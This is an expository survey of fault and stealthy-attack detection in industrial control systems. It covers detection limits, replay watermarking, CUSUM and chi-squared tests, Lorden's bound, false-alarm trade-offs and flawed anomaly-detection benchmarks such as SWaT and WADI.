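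More readings can make an error easier to detect. If the noise is independent between readings, the KL divergence adds up, and after 100 readings it reaches 2. Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance only to 1, which rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, as stated in *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024), gives a tighter limit of √(1 − e^(−KL)). Here that is 0.93, so the error probabilities sum to at least 0.07. For the best possible test, the sum is about 0.32 after 100 readings and below 0.002 after 1,000.

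A small fault therefore takes many readings to detect, which lengthens the detection delay, and the number of readings grows quickly as the fault shrinks. In Tulsiani's example, telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes at least 3,200 tosses if the answer must be right at least nine times in ten whichever coin it is. If the bias is half as large, the minimum is four times as many tosses.

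Waiting also helps only against noise that averages out. If the inflow meter has a small unknown bias that shifts every residual by 2 millimetres, the monitor can't distinguish the fault from the bias, no matter how many readings it takes.

### Stealth against every possible detector

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealth in terms of all possible tests, so the definition covers any cleverer test an engineer might devise to catch attacks that the usual ones miss.

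Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector is ever more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than in normal operation. This happens exactly when the KL divergence between records from the attack and records from normal operation is zero, however long the records are. Their graded version, ε-stealthiness, concerns how fast evidence of the attack builds up. If a detector may miss a fixed share of attacks, say 10%, a longer record lets it keep to that limit with fewer false alarms. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector can make the false-alarm probability shrink faster than roughly e^(−εk) after k readings. Bai and colleagues show that ε corresponds to the KL divergence per reading.

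An attack that is "stealthy" in this sense can simply be slow to detect, because unless ε is zero, the total evidence keeps growing for as long as the attack continues.

The definition also makes it possible to calculate how much harm an attack can do at a given level of stealth. Bai and colleagues measure harm as the loss of accuracy in the controller's estimate of the plant's state. For a plant with one sensor and ε = 0.02, their formula implies that an attack can increase the mean squared error by at most about 31% of the residual's normal variance. With the tank's 10-millimetre standard deviation, that is an extra error of less than 6 millimetres. At ε = 0, the attacker cannot reduce the accuracy at all.

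This result only seems to contradict the first power grid example, where generators became unstable with no trace in the readings, because the assumptions differ. Bai and colleagues consider only plants without invariant zeros, and their adversary can replace the commands to the actuators but cannot tamper with the sensors. Together, the two papers are encouraging for designers because they show that in a plant with no zero dynamics and with trustworthy sensors, false commands that leave no evidence also do not damage the estimate.

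Bai and colleagues also identify the two signs of an attack. The spread of the individual residuals can change, or successive residuals that should be independent can become related. A monitor that checks only the size of each residual misses the second sign. Van Beers and colleagues found a similar warning in their drones' rotor speeds.

The definition compares two sets of possible records, but a monitor has only the one record that occurred. In *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Marelli, Sui and colleagues (2020) therefore ask whether an attack changes the long-run statistics of a single record. If it does, a monitor can detect the attack with any desired level of confidence by waiting long enough. Their condition also covers plants that are non-linear or change over time, and it detects two example attacks that commonly used statistics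 miss. The exact check takes too much computation, so they use an approximation that misses slightly more attacks. By their definition, any attack that ends is stealthy in the long run. To catch a brief attack, the monitor has to use a limited window of recent readings, and its confidence depends on the lengths of the window and the attack.

### All-knowing adversaries and ordinary faults

The adversary in the 2012 theorem knows every equation of the plant and its full state at every moment, and has unlimited computing power. No real intruder has all of that, so the theorem sets an upper limit on what an attack could achieve. But an attacker can sometimes reach that limit with much less knowledge. In the water network, the adversary needed to know only a single coefficient of the layout, and did not need to know the starting state.

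The essential difference between an attack and a fault, according to Marelli and colleagues, is that nobody designs a fault to hide. For changes in the two loads to stay undetected in the first power grid, the loads had to keep an exact relation to each other at every instant. Two loads that changed by accident would almost never do so. If only one changed, the monitor would have one unknown input and a path by which to detect it.

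Random faults can also be undetectable. The tank's constant offset and the leak through an unmetered outlet each involve one sensor and no coordination. Errors hidden because several changes cancel out are nearly always deliberate. Accidents, however, very often cause errors in quantities that no instrument measures, so monitoring for faults mostly means finding out which instruments are missing.

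A feedback controller does coordinate its response with a fault, but this doesn't make it an exception, because the compensation shows in its commands, as it did in the pump's speed when the original tank leaked.

The theorem also assumes that the plant is linear, but real plants are linear only near one operating point. An attack based on the linear equations will leave traces as the plant moves away from that point, which a reservoir that keeps losing water eventually does. But a monitor built on the same equations has to tolerate its own modelling errors, so more attacks can go undetected. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) describes attacks on uncertain non-linear plants that make the hidden part of the state grow without limit while having a negligible effect on the output. According to the paper, detectors that assume a linear model cannot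 catch them.

The basic argument, that identical readings lead to identical verdicts, does not depend on linearity. It also applies to a camera that records the same image of two different scenes and to a safety switch that reads a corrupted sensor.

### Secret test signals

Active monitors have no advantage against the all-knowing adversary, but engineers have studied them for years because they work against cruder attacks that replay recorded readings, as Stuxnet did.

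A monitor can sometimes detect a replay attack, even though replayed readings have exactly the same statistics as real ones. Whether it can depends on the plant, according to the survey *Active Detection against Replay Attack* by Liu, Mo and Johansson. A monitor bases its predictions partly on recent readings, so during a replay its predictions start to follow the recording. In some plants, the initial mismatch between prediction and recording dies away, and the monitor's detection rate falls to its false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. In others, the mismatch grows, and the monitor is certain to catch the replay eventually.

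For plants of the first type, the control engineers Mo and Sinopoli proposed a secret test signal, which later papers call a physical watermark. The controller adds a small random change to each command and keeps a record of it. The real plant's response to that change should show up in the readings, but a recording contains the response to earlier changes instead.

In the original tank, for example, the controller could raise or lower the pump's flow by 0.6 cubic metres an hour, choosing at random every ten minutes. Each choice moves the level up or down by 1 centimetre over the ten minutes. If an intruder replays yesterday's readings, about half of the replayed movements will be in the opposite direction to the predicted ones, and each of those leaves a gap of 2 centimetres between the reading and the prediction. After an hour or two, the replay is easy to detect. The signal would also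 reveal a level sensor stuck at 2.0 metres, which matters at a site that nobody visits, but it would not reveal the 40-centimetre offset.

The success against replays is consistent with the theorem. A replay discards the live readings, including the response to the test signal. The all-knowing adversary leaves that response in place and hides only the effects of the attack, which it can do without knowing the secret signal. Pasqualetti and colleagues also conclude that replay is not the worst case. Some intruders fall between these two because they model the physical process well enough to imitate its response. Liu and colleagues report that Rubio-Hernán and co-workers showed the original scheme failing against such an adversary and proposed using several watermarks.

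A test signal worsens control because it deliberately makes the controller's commands slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues show that the increase in control cost, a combined score for straying from the target and for using the actuators, is proportional to the signal's variance. The average increase in the squared residual during a replay is also proportional to the variance, so doubling the variance doubles both the evidence of a replay and the added control cost. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) reports a control cost of 0.79 for a process with two pumps and no test signal. Random noise raised it to 1.04, an increase of 32%. Random delays in the control signal raised it to only 0.87, an increase of 10%, and allowed faster detection of the replay.

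Another way to limit the loss of control performance is to add the signal less often. Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) limit how often, on average, the controller may add it in normal operation, and choose when to add it based on the current probability of an attack. A third approach leaves the commands unchanged. Each sensor transforms its readings in a way that only the receiver can undo, so a replayed recording no longer decodes properly. According to Liu and colleagues, this does not reduce control performance when there is no attack, and it also helps to locate the replay. However, many older sensors cannot do the transformation.

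### What designers can change

Designers can check whether a plant allows undetectable errors before anyone builds the monitor, because the answer depends on the plant's layout. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, give a test for linear plants with noise. The designer lists the actuators and sensors that an intruder might reach and computes the rank of a matrix built from the plant's equations. The designer can tell from the rank whether every possible manipulation of those channels changes the residual. If some manipulation does not, Sui and colleagues prove that a hidden manipulation can push the plant arbitrarily far from its proper state.

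The designer can find out which sensors and actuators most need protection by removing one channel from the list and repeating the test. Protecting only those costs less than securing everything, and the 14-bus grid suggests that one well-chosen reading can help more than dozens of others. The test covers manipulations that leave no trace. Sui and colleagues give a separate condition for manipulations that change the residual only slightly, which can be detected in theory but are difficult to detect in practice.

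The analysis assumes that the plant and the monitor agree at the start, so it does not cover a sensor that was wrong from the beginning. Calibration covers that case. When the monitor is first switched on, an engineer can measure the depth of the tank with a dipstick, which establishes the starting state and reveals any constant offset in the sensor.

A second level sensor of the same make, on the same cable, can fail in the same way at the same time or be compromised by the same intruder, so that both give the same wrong reading. A pressure gauge at the bottom of the tank, on its own connection, is a better check even if it is less accurate. At a site where nobody will pay for another instrument, a technician who visits weekly with a dipstick and a sample bottle can find both the offset and the contaminated water, though either could go unnoticed for up to a week.

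## How fast can a monitor raise an alarm, and at what rate of false alarms?

Even a fault that changes the residual takes time to stand out from the noise. How long depends on the size of the fault, the test the monitor applies to the readings, and how many false alarms the owner will accept.

### Two tests on the same eleven readings

The chi-squared test checks each reading separately. The monitor divides the residual by its usual standard deviation, squares the result, and raises an alarm if the square passes a threshold. With several sensors, it combines their residuals r into one number, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ is the matrix of their usual variances and covariances. If the noise follows a bell curve, z follows the chi-squared distribution, and an engineer can look up the threshold for any false alarm rate. For one sensor and a 1% chance of a false alarm per reading, the threshold is 6.63.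 In the tank, where the residual has a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the residual must reach about 26 millimetres to set off the alarm.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, also uses past readings. The monitor keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. At each reading it adds the residual and subtracts a small allowance, and if the total falls below zero it goes back to zero:

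S = max(0, previous S + residual − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the total, S, passes a threshold, and S then restarts from zero. The allowance keeps pulling S down while the tank is working normally, but a lasting upward shift larger than the allowance makes S climb. For a shift of known size in normally distributed noise, the best allowance is half the shift, so a monitor designed to detect a 10-millimetre shift subtracts 5 millimetres. A second, mirror-image total detects downward shifts.

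In the invented series below, a fault adds about 10 millimetres to the residual from the sixth reading onwards.

| Reading | Residual (mm) | Chi-squared value (alarm above 6.63) | CUSUM total in mm (alarm above 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 1.96 | 9 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.81 | 13 |
| 8 | 17 | 2.89 | 25 |
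| 9 | 5 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.44 | 32 |
| 11 | 15 | 2.25 | **42** |

The comparison is fair because both thresholds give a false alarm about once in 100 readings. The chi-squared value stays below half its threshold because it reflects one reading at a time, and no single residual here is unusual. The CUSUM raises an alarm at the eleventh reading, because a run of six high residuals is unlikely to be chance. On average, the CUSUM takes about 7 readings to detect a shift of this size, and the chi-squared test takes about 17.

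The chi-squared test is the faster of the two when the jump is large. If a fault suddenly adds 40 millimetres, the chi-squared test catches it on the first reading 92% of the time, while a CUSUM starting from zero does so half the time. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, note that a test on the latest reading alone gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. Both tests take almost no computing power, so a monitor can run both.

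An engineer who expects an intruder cannot know what the false readings will look like. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) therefore feed the chi-squared value z into the CUSUM instead of the residual, so that the CUSUM responds to unusual deviations in any direction. The average of z in normal operation equals the number of sensors, and the allowance must exceed that average, or the total climbs until it raises a false alarm. The threshold is harder to set than the chi-squared test's because no exact formula links it to the false alarm rate, as *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) points out. Murguia and Ruths compute the threshold with an approximation that they can make as accurate as they like.

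### Lorden's bound

The American statistician Gary Lorden asked how short the detection delay can be for any monitor at all, if its false alarms are on average at least T readings apart. He published the answer in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971). When T is large,

worst-case detection delay ≥ about ln(T) / KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence for one reading, the measure of evidence from the previous section.

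*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) sets out the assumptions that the readings are independent and that they follow one known distribution before the fault and another known distribution after it. "Worst-case" means that the fault begins at the moment, and after the run of readings, that delay the alarm most. For a CUSUM, that is when the total is zero.

The logarithm comes from the general form of the CUSUM, which adds up, for each reading, the logarithm of how many times likelier that reading is with the fault than without it. (The tank's version in millimetres is the same sum in different units.) Once the fault is present, the sum rises by an average of KL per reading, by the definition of KL. In a healthy plant, a sum started at any given reading has at most a 1-in-T chance of ever reaching ln(T), and Lorden proved that false alarms are then at least T readings apart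 on average. A threshold of ln(T) is therefore high enough to keep false alarms that rare, and the sum takes about ln(T) / KL readings to reach it after the fault begins. Lorden also proved that, for very large T, no other test does better.

Suppose the tank's monitor takes a reading every second and the owner accepts one false alarm a year. T is then 31.5 million and its logarithm is 17.3. A fault that shifts the residual by 5 millimetres, half a standard deviation, has a KL divergence of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125, so the delay is about 138 seconds. For a shift of 1 millimetre, a tenth of a standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the delay is about 58 minutes, 25 times as long.

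Making false alarms rarer adds relatively little delay. A utility with 1,000 such tanks might accept one false alarm a year from all of them together, which multiplies T by 1,000. The delay in detecting the 5-millimetre shift then rises from 138 seconds to about 193.

These figures are estimates, because the bound is exact only in the limit. For bell-curve noise and small shifts, a closer approximation to the CUSUM's delay is (ln(T × KL) − 1) / KL, which gives about 114 seconds and 37 minutes for the single tank. Under both formulas, making false alarms rare enough for 1,000 tanks adds 55 seconds to the shorter delay. Making false alarms rarer lengthens the chi-squared test's delay far more. Limited to one false alarm a year, it takes nearly seven weeks on average to detect the 5-millimetre shift.

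Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see on a plot of the readings. The shift began at the 500th reading, and a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 caught it 60 readings later. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at the 112th reading. In the tank, 60 readings take about one minute, much less than 37 minutes, but a threshold of 2 allows a false alarm about every 1,000 readings, or every 17 minutes.

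Real plants break Lorden's assumptions, including the assumption that the size of a fault is known in advance. A CUSUM tuned to a 5-millimetre shift subtracts 2.5 millimetres at every reading, so its total still tends to drift back towards zero after a real shift of 1 millimetre. With one false alarm a year allowed, that monitor takes more than two days to catch the 1-millimetre shift, which a correctly tuned one would catch in 37 minutes. The remedy is to run several totals that subtract different amounts, or to estimate the size of the shift from the readings. Lorden showed that, for a broad family of distributions, the second approach comes close to the bound whatever the size of the shift.

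The readings are also unlikely to be independent, since a ripple that lasts ten seconds affects ten readings in a row. A monitor that counts those as ten separate pieces of evidence will raise more false alarms than its designer intended. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, reports that Lai proved in 1998 that the CUSUM stays close to optimal for dependent readings under certain conditions. But it then has to use the correct probabilities for those readings, which an engineer has to estimate from the plant's records.

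Finally, the bound applies only to faults that persist. An error that shifts the residual by 5 millimetres for 30 seconds will usually end before the total reaches the threshold.

### Why most alarms can be false

A simpler, hypothetical monitor checks a plant once an hour. It has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check and catches 90% of real events. One real event happens each year and is present at a single check.

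A year has 8,760 hourly checks, so the monitor raises about 88 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is

0.9 / (0.9 + 87.6) ≈ 1%

An operator who investigates every alarm will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100, even though the monitor is 90% sensitive and 99% specific.

This is the base-rate fallacy, in which people judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to programs that detect intruders in computer systems and argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. His argument holds in the example, where catching every real event would raise the share of real alarms only from 1.0% to 1.1%, but lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% per check would raise it to about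 half.

A false-alarm percentage also means little without the number of checks. With one check every second, the same 1% gives 864 false alarms a day, so it is more useful to tell the people who will answer the alarms how long they can expect to go between false ones.

Lorden's formula suggests that, for faults that last, a monitor can raise far fewer false alarms with little added delay. For a monitor that reads the tank every second, cutting false alarms from 88 a year to one adds 36 seconds to the delay in detecting a 5-millimetre shift and 15 minutes for a 1-millimetre shift. In practice, false alarms are harder to reduce because the formula covers only the noise that the designer modelled. A technician who opens a drain valve without telling anyone also moves the residual, and raising the threshold a little will not make the resulting alarms rare.

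The acceptable rate of false alarms depends partly on money. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) proposes choosing the threshold by weighing the damage expected during the detection delay against the cost of false alarms. In an invented example for the tank, a technician's wasted trip costs $200, each second that a 5-millimetre fault goes undetected costs $1, and one such fault occurs each year. By Lorden's estimate, a monitor with one false alarm a year costs $338 annually. The cheapest setting allows one false alarm in 25 years and costs $172 annually, because it adds only 26 seconds to the delay. A lower threshold would be better for a fault whose damage grows with time, such as a slow rise towards the brim.

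### Damage possible without an alarm

All these calculations assume that the fault does not react to the monitor. An intruder who knows the threshold can stay just below it, and if the engineer lowers the threshold, the intruder can falsify the readings by less. The detection rate against such an attack is zero at every threshold, so that rate cannot be used to compare monitors.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed another measure. For each threshold, they calculate how far an attacker could push a critical quantity, such as a water level, per unit of time without raising an alarm, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. If two monitors raise false alarms equally often, the better one allows less damage.

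The measure favours the CUSUM because it holds a hidden attacker to smaller sustained errors, as the eleven readings can illustrate. Under the chi-squared test, an attacker who can predict the monitor's calculations can falsify every reading by just under 26 millimetres indefinitely. Under the CUSUM, the attacker can use up the 35-millimetre threshold once, after which an error of more than the 5-millimetre allowance in any reading would set off the alarm. If the monitor bases each prediction on the previous reading, these errors accumulate, and the CUSUM slows the attack without stopping it.

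Urbina and colleagues tested the idea on a room-sized water treatment plant. They began with ordinary attacks, setting both tests to a 1% false alarm probability. Both tests caught a false acidity reading, but only the CUSUM caught an attack in which the acid pump kept running while false messages reported that it was off. The CUSUM also caught every random attack they tried, but this result doesn't show whether it would catch an attacker who adapts to it.

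They then attacked a tank's level sensor so that it reported a slower rise than the real one. The controller shut the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres, so the attacker had to make the reported level at least 0.3 metres too low to cause an overflow. Across 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, the test on single readings prevented an overflow only at thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. A CUSUM test set to one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any overflow.

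The CUSUM performs clearly better, but it still raises more than eight false alarms a day, far more than one a year. Urbina and colleagues call this rate tolerable. It may be in a staffed control room, but it is too high for a remote tank that someone has to drive out to check. The rate is also a rough estimate, because it is based on about three false alarms in only eight hours of normal operation.

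A better plant model also slowed the attacker. In the acidity experiment, an attacker facing the best of three models needed over five minutes to bring the water below pH 5, the level at which acid damages the plant's filters. With either of the other two models, the attacker needed less than three minutes. None of the models could keep the water above pH 5 indefinitely.

The CUSUM also did better on traffic recorded at a large working water utility in the United States with more than 100 controllers, where the false alarms came from real operation. Predicting each signal from both its own past and a related signal further reduced the damage an attacker could do, if the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

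In a simulated power grid, the damage from an attack depended on the controller as well as the monitor. A hidden attack on the actuators could disturb the grid's frequency only temporarily if the controller corrected for both accumulated and current error. A false sensor reading did lasting harm whether or not the controller corrected for accumulated error, because the controller was correcting towards the wrong value.

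Later work has adapted the measure. Murguia and Ruths (Ruths also worked on the 2016 study) tune the chi-squared test and the CUSUM to the same false alarm rate and calculate how far an attack that raises no alarms can push the plant. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) also has the defender choose the mean time between false alarms. It proposes changing this setting at random each period, so that some periods have few false alarms and others restrict a hidden attacker more.

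*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) also counts an attack as hidden if it raises alarms at the monitor's usual false alarm rate, because those alarms would not arouse suspicion. The tank in the testbed could therefore produce eight alarms a day during an attack and still look normal. An assessment that considers only silent attacks can underestimate the damage unless somebody investigates every alarm.

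Bai and colleagues object, more basically, that any measure tied to a particular test cannot show what an attacker could do against a better one. Their own measure avoids this problem by bounding the harm that a hidden attack can do to a given plant, whichever monitor the owner buys, so it cannot help the owner choose between two monitors. The damage-without-alarm curve can help with that choice, but only, as Urbina and colleagues acknowledge, for attacks that leave some trace in the residual.

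## How well do anomaly detectors trained on plant data perform?

The tank's monitor relies on a flow balance equation written by an engineer. A water plant can have more than a hundred signals, and nobody has written such an equation for most of them. Researchers therefore train models on recordings of normal operation and use the models' errors as residuals. Many of these detectors have near-perfect published scores, but most of those scores poorly predict how a detector would perform in a working plant.

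### From normal data to an alarm

A forecasting detector predicts each sensor's next reading from the last few readings, and its error is the difference between the prediction and the actual reading. A reconstruction detector compresses the current readings into a smaller set of numbers, then rebuilds the readings from them. It rebuilds them accurately only when they relate to each other as the training readings did.

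In the example of the leaking tank, suppose the pump's flow stays close to the inflow in the training data, so one number is enough to store both. During the leak, the inflow is 6 cubic metres an hour and the pump's flow is 5.5. The detector stores roughly their average and reconstructs both as 5.75. Each value is off by 0.25, and this error can raise an alarm even though nobody programmed a flow-balance rule into the detector.

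The simplest reconstruction method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which normal readings vary most and rebuilds every reading from those alone. An autoencoder does something similar with a neural network, which can also capture nonlinear relationships. Other detectors model which sensors affect which. One of the best known, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), learns links between sensors and forecasts each reading from the sensors linked to it, as Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) explain in *PhaseNet++*.

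An error of 1 means something different for a flow than for a pressure, so the errors need a common scale. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the usual steps. The detector divides each sensor's error by its normal spread and takes the largest result at each moment as the anomaly score. An engineer can set the alarm threshold from normal data alone. If the threshold is set at the 99th percentile of the training scores, about 1% of normal moments should set off the alarm, as long as the plant keeps behaving as it did during training.

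### Four public datasets

Researchers test these detectors mainly on four recordings. The organisers staged the attacks in each, so they know when each attack began and ended.

| Dataset | Plant | Signals | Normal recording | Recording with attacks | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Six-stage water treatment testbed | 51 | 7 days | 4 days | 36 |
| WADI | Water distribution testbed | 123 | 14 days | 2 days | 15 |
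| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water-treatment rigs linked to a power-plant simulator | 79 | About 11 days | Under 5 days | 50 |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network of a town | 43 | 1 year, hourly | 6 months and 3 months, hourly | 7 and 7 |

These numbers vary slightly between papers. HAI has several releases, and the one in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) has 59 signals. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) counts 35 separate attack periods in SWaT and 14 in WADI.

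The attacks also differ greatly in length. One SWaT attack lasted about ten hours. It made up about 70% of the attack time that Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) scored in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, so a detector that catches only this attack can score quite well if it is scored by the second.

### Why high scores mislead

Most papers report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

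The formula counts each moment of an attack as a hit if the detector flags it and as a miss otherwise. Many papers then apply point adjustment, which counts every moment of an attack as a hit if the detector flagged at least one of them.

Suppose a 2,000-minute recording contains two 100-minute attacks. One detector flags 5% of the minutes at random. Another flags every minute of one attack, misses the other, and raises no false alarms.

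| Detector | Attack minutes flagged | Normal minutes flagged | F1 | F1 after point adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Finds one attack | 100 of 200 | 0 of 1,800 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The random detector has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one minute of each attack. Point adjustment then raises its hits from 10 to 200, and the random detector scores higher than the one whose hits were not due to chance.

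The rule has some logic, since one alarm is enough to send a technician to the plant. But the random detector would also have sent the technician out on false alarms every 20 minutes, and these barely lower the adjusted score.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* how much point adjustment can raise scores on real benchmarks. Random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI with point adjustment, as good as the best published detectors, but only 0.216 and 0.109 without it. A detector that always kept its alarm on would also score about 0.216 on SWaT without point adjustment.

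Researchers have since proposed other measures. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested eleven of them on six benchmarks, none from the four plants. On the largest benchmark, a single run of random scores came within 10% of the best real detector on at most 11% of the recordings under any measure. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random runs, random scores came that close on 98% of the recordings under affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms near an attack, but on only 8% under two measures that summarise the trade-off between precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attack moments flagged). Researchers who train a detector many times and publish the best run inflate its score in the same way.

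The weakness of affiliation F1 also shows up on SWaT. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), random scores got 0.69 on this measure, ahead of PCA at 0.62 and a convolutional neural network at 0.12. On a precision–recall measure, the order was reversed: 0.82 for the network, 0.77 for PCA and 0.20 for random scores.

The recordings can be at fault too. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and a collection called OMNI, and made four criticisms:

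- **Many problems are trivial.** A single line of code, with settings fitted to each recording, solved 316 of Yahoo's 367.
- **Anomalies are far too common.** In some NASA recordings, one anomaly fills more than half of the test data.
- **Labels are wrong.** A record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, but Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that were just as unusual. A detector that found those would lose marks for false alarms.
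- **Anomalies cluster near the end,** probably because many machines run until they fail. A program that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh did not examine the four plant datasets, but some of their criticisms apply to those datasets too. *CANDI* (2026) reports that attacks fill 12% of SWaT's test recording. At that density, more than 90% of a monitor's alarms can be correct, even if 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be false in a plant with one event a year. The high density does let researchers test a detector on dozens of attacks without waiting years for them.

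Simple methods also appear to do well on the plant datasets. Sarfraz and colleagues, whose tests included SWaT and WADI, found that basic methods such as PCA matched or beat elaborate neural networks. Linear models built to imitate the trained networks performed about as well as the networks themselves. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm*, PCA had an F1 of 0.33 on WADI and 0.35 on SWaT, compared with 0.29 and 0.42 for the convolutional network.

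Even for a single method, the score depends heavily on the test procedure. PCA scored 0.35 on SWaT in one study and 0.81 in Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues' *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026). Ozbek and colleagues used labelled attacks to help choose the threshold, but a plant that has never been attacked has none to use. They also split individual moments randomly between the training and test sets, so a test moment could come seconds after a training moment. The two studies differ in other ways, so these choices may not explain the whole gap.

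Evaluations also differ in where their normal test data come from. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* takes them from the end of SWaT's normal recording instead of from the days with attacks, although most moments on those days were normal too. Bommireddy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.91 on SWaT without point adjustment, but their normal test data also come from the same pool as their training data, and they warn that their score is not directly comparable with other published ones. Such a test can show whether a detector separates attacks from the normal operation it was trained on, but not whether it can handle later changes in normal operation, as an installed detector must.

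### When normal operation changes

Shi and colleagues measured what happens when it changes. They took the residuals of five detectors on three datasets, SWaT, WADI and HAI, giving fifteen detector–dataset pairs. Four of the detectors, including GDN, use neural networks. The fifth, GeCo, automatically derives models of the plant's process from records of normal operation.

For each pair, they computed the mean and covariance of the residuals in the normal training data, which they call the reference. They scored every test moment by its distance from the reference, measured as half the chi-squared value from the previous section. The results therefore describe the detectors' residuals under a common score, and a detector's own alarm rule might do better or worse.

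With the threshold at the 99th percentile of normal training data, about 1% of normal test moments should have set off an alarm. On SWaT, all four neural detectors raised alarms in 78% to 80% of normal moments, equivalent to about 19 hours a day. GeCo raised alarms in only 1.3% of normal moments and still flagged 69% of attack moments.

The cause is drift, a lasting change in what normal operation looks like. Sensors age, filters clog and operators change set points. Shi and colleagues did not identify the physical cause on SWaT, but *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports a possible cause, which is that the chemical analysers' readings shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. That study left those sensors out of its training data. A shift of that size in the tank's residual would be 18 centimetres, seven times the chi-squared alarm limit.

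Drift differed by dataset. GDN's residuals grew throughout the test recording on SWaT, jumped once and stayed high on WADI, and hardly changed on HAI.

An obvious remedy is to keep the reference up to date. Shi and colleagues recalculated it every hour from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. To keep attacks out of the reference, they added a guard that skipped the recalculation if more than 20% of the previous hour had looked abnormal. They also tried updating only the alarm threshold. The table gives the SWaT results as the share of attack moments flagged, followed by the share of normal moments flagged.

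| Detector | Nothing updated | Threshold updated | Reference and threshold updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

Updating FuSAGNet, whose alarm had been on nearly all the time, let it catch 71% of attack moments with few false alarms. NSIBF needed only a new threshold. GeCo had no drift problem, and updating its reference left it unable to detect attacks.

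The ten-hour attack explains much of the harm. A few hours into it, much of the 12-hour window is attack data, which is then included in the new reference as normal behavior. The guard kept enough attack data out of the reference for FuSAGNet but not for TranAD or GeCo. From the residuals alone, a plant that has settled into a new routine can look much like one several hours into an attack. In a staffed plant, someone can confirm that a new filter explains the change before updating the reference, but an unattended monitor has to operate without that confirmation.

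On WADI, updating helped the three detectors whose residuals had jumped. Shi and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. GDN's AUC rose from 0.45 to 0.79. Updating lowered the AUC for the two WADI detectors without serious drift and for all five detectors on HAI.

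This suggests updating the reference only where the residuals have moved well away from their training level. Shi and colleagues measured the residuals in a typical hour by the squared distance that the score uses. They left the reference alone if this distance was less than 3 times its expected value, and updated it if it was more than 10 times that value. The average AUC over the fifteen pairs was 0.809 with this rule, 0.751 with no updating and 0.759 with updating everywhere.

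The rule needs more testing before anyone relies on it. It used the whole recording to decide whether to update, which a live monitor cannot do. It also transferred poorly to a distillation plant that runs in short batches, where updating improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings for which the rule recommended it and worsened them on 8.

Even on HAI, a dataset with little drift, a threshold intended to flag 0.5% of normal moments flagged 2.2% with GDN's residuals. GDN's overall AUC was 0.89, but its AUC for individual attacks ranged from 0.25 to 0.999. For the attack at 0.25, GDN usually gave normal operation a higher anomaly score than the attack.

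### Attacks hidden in the training data

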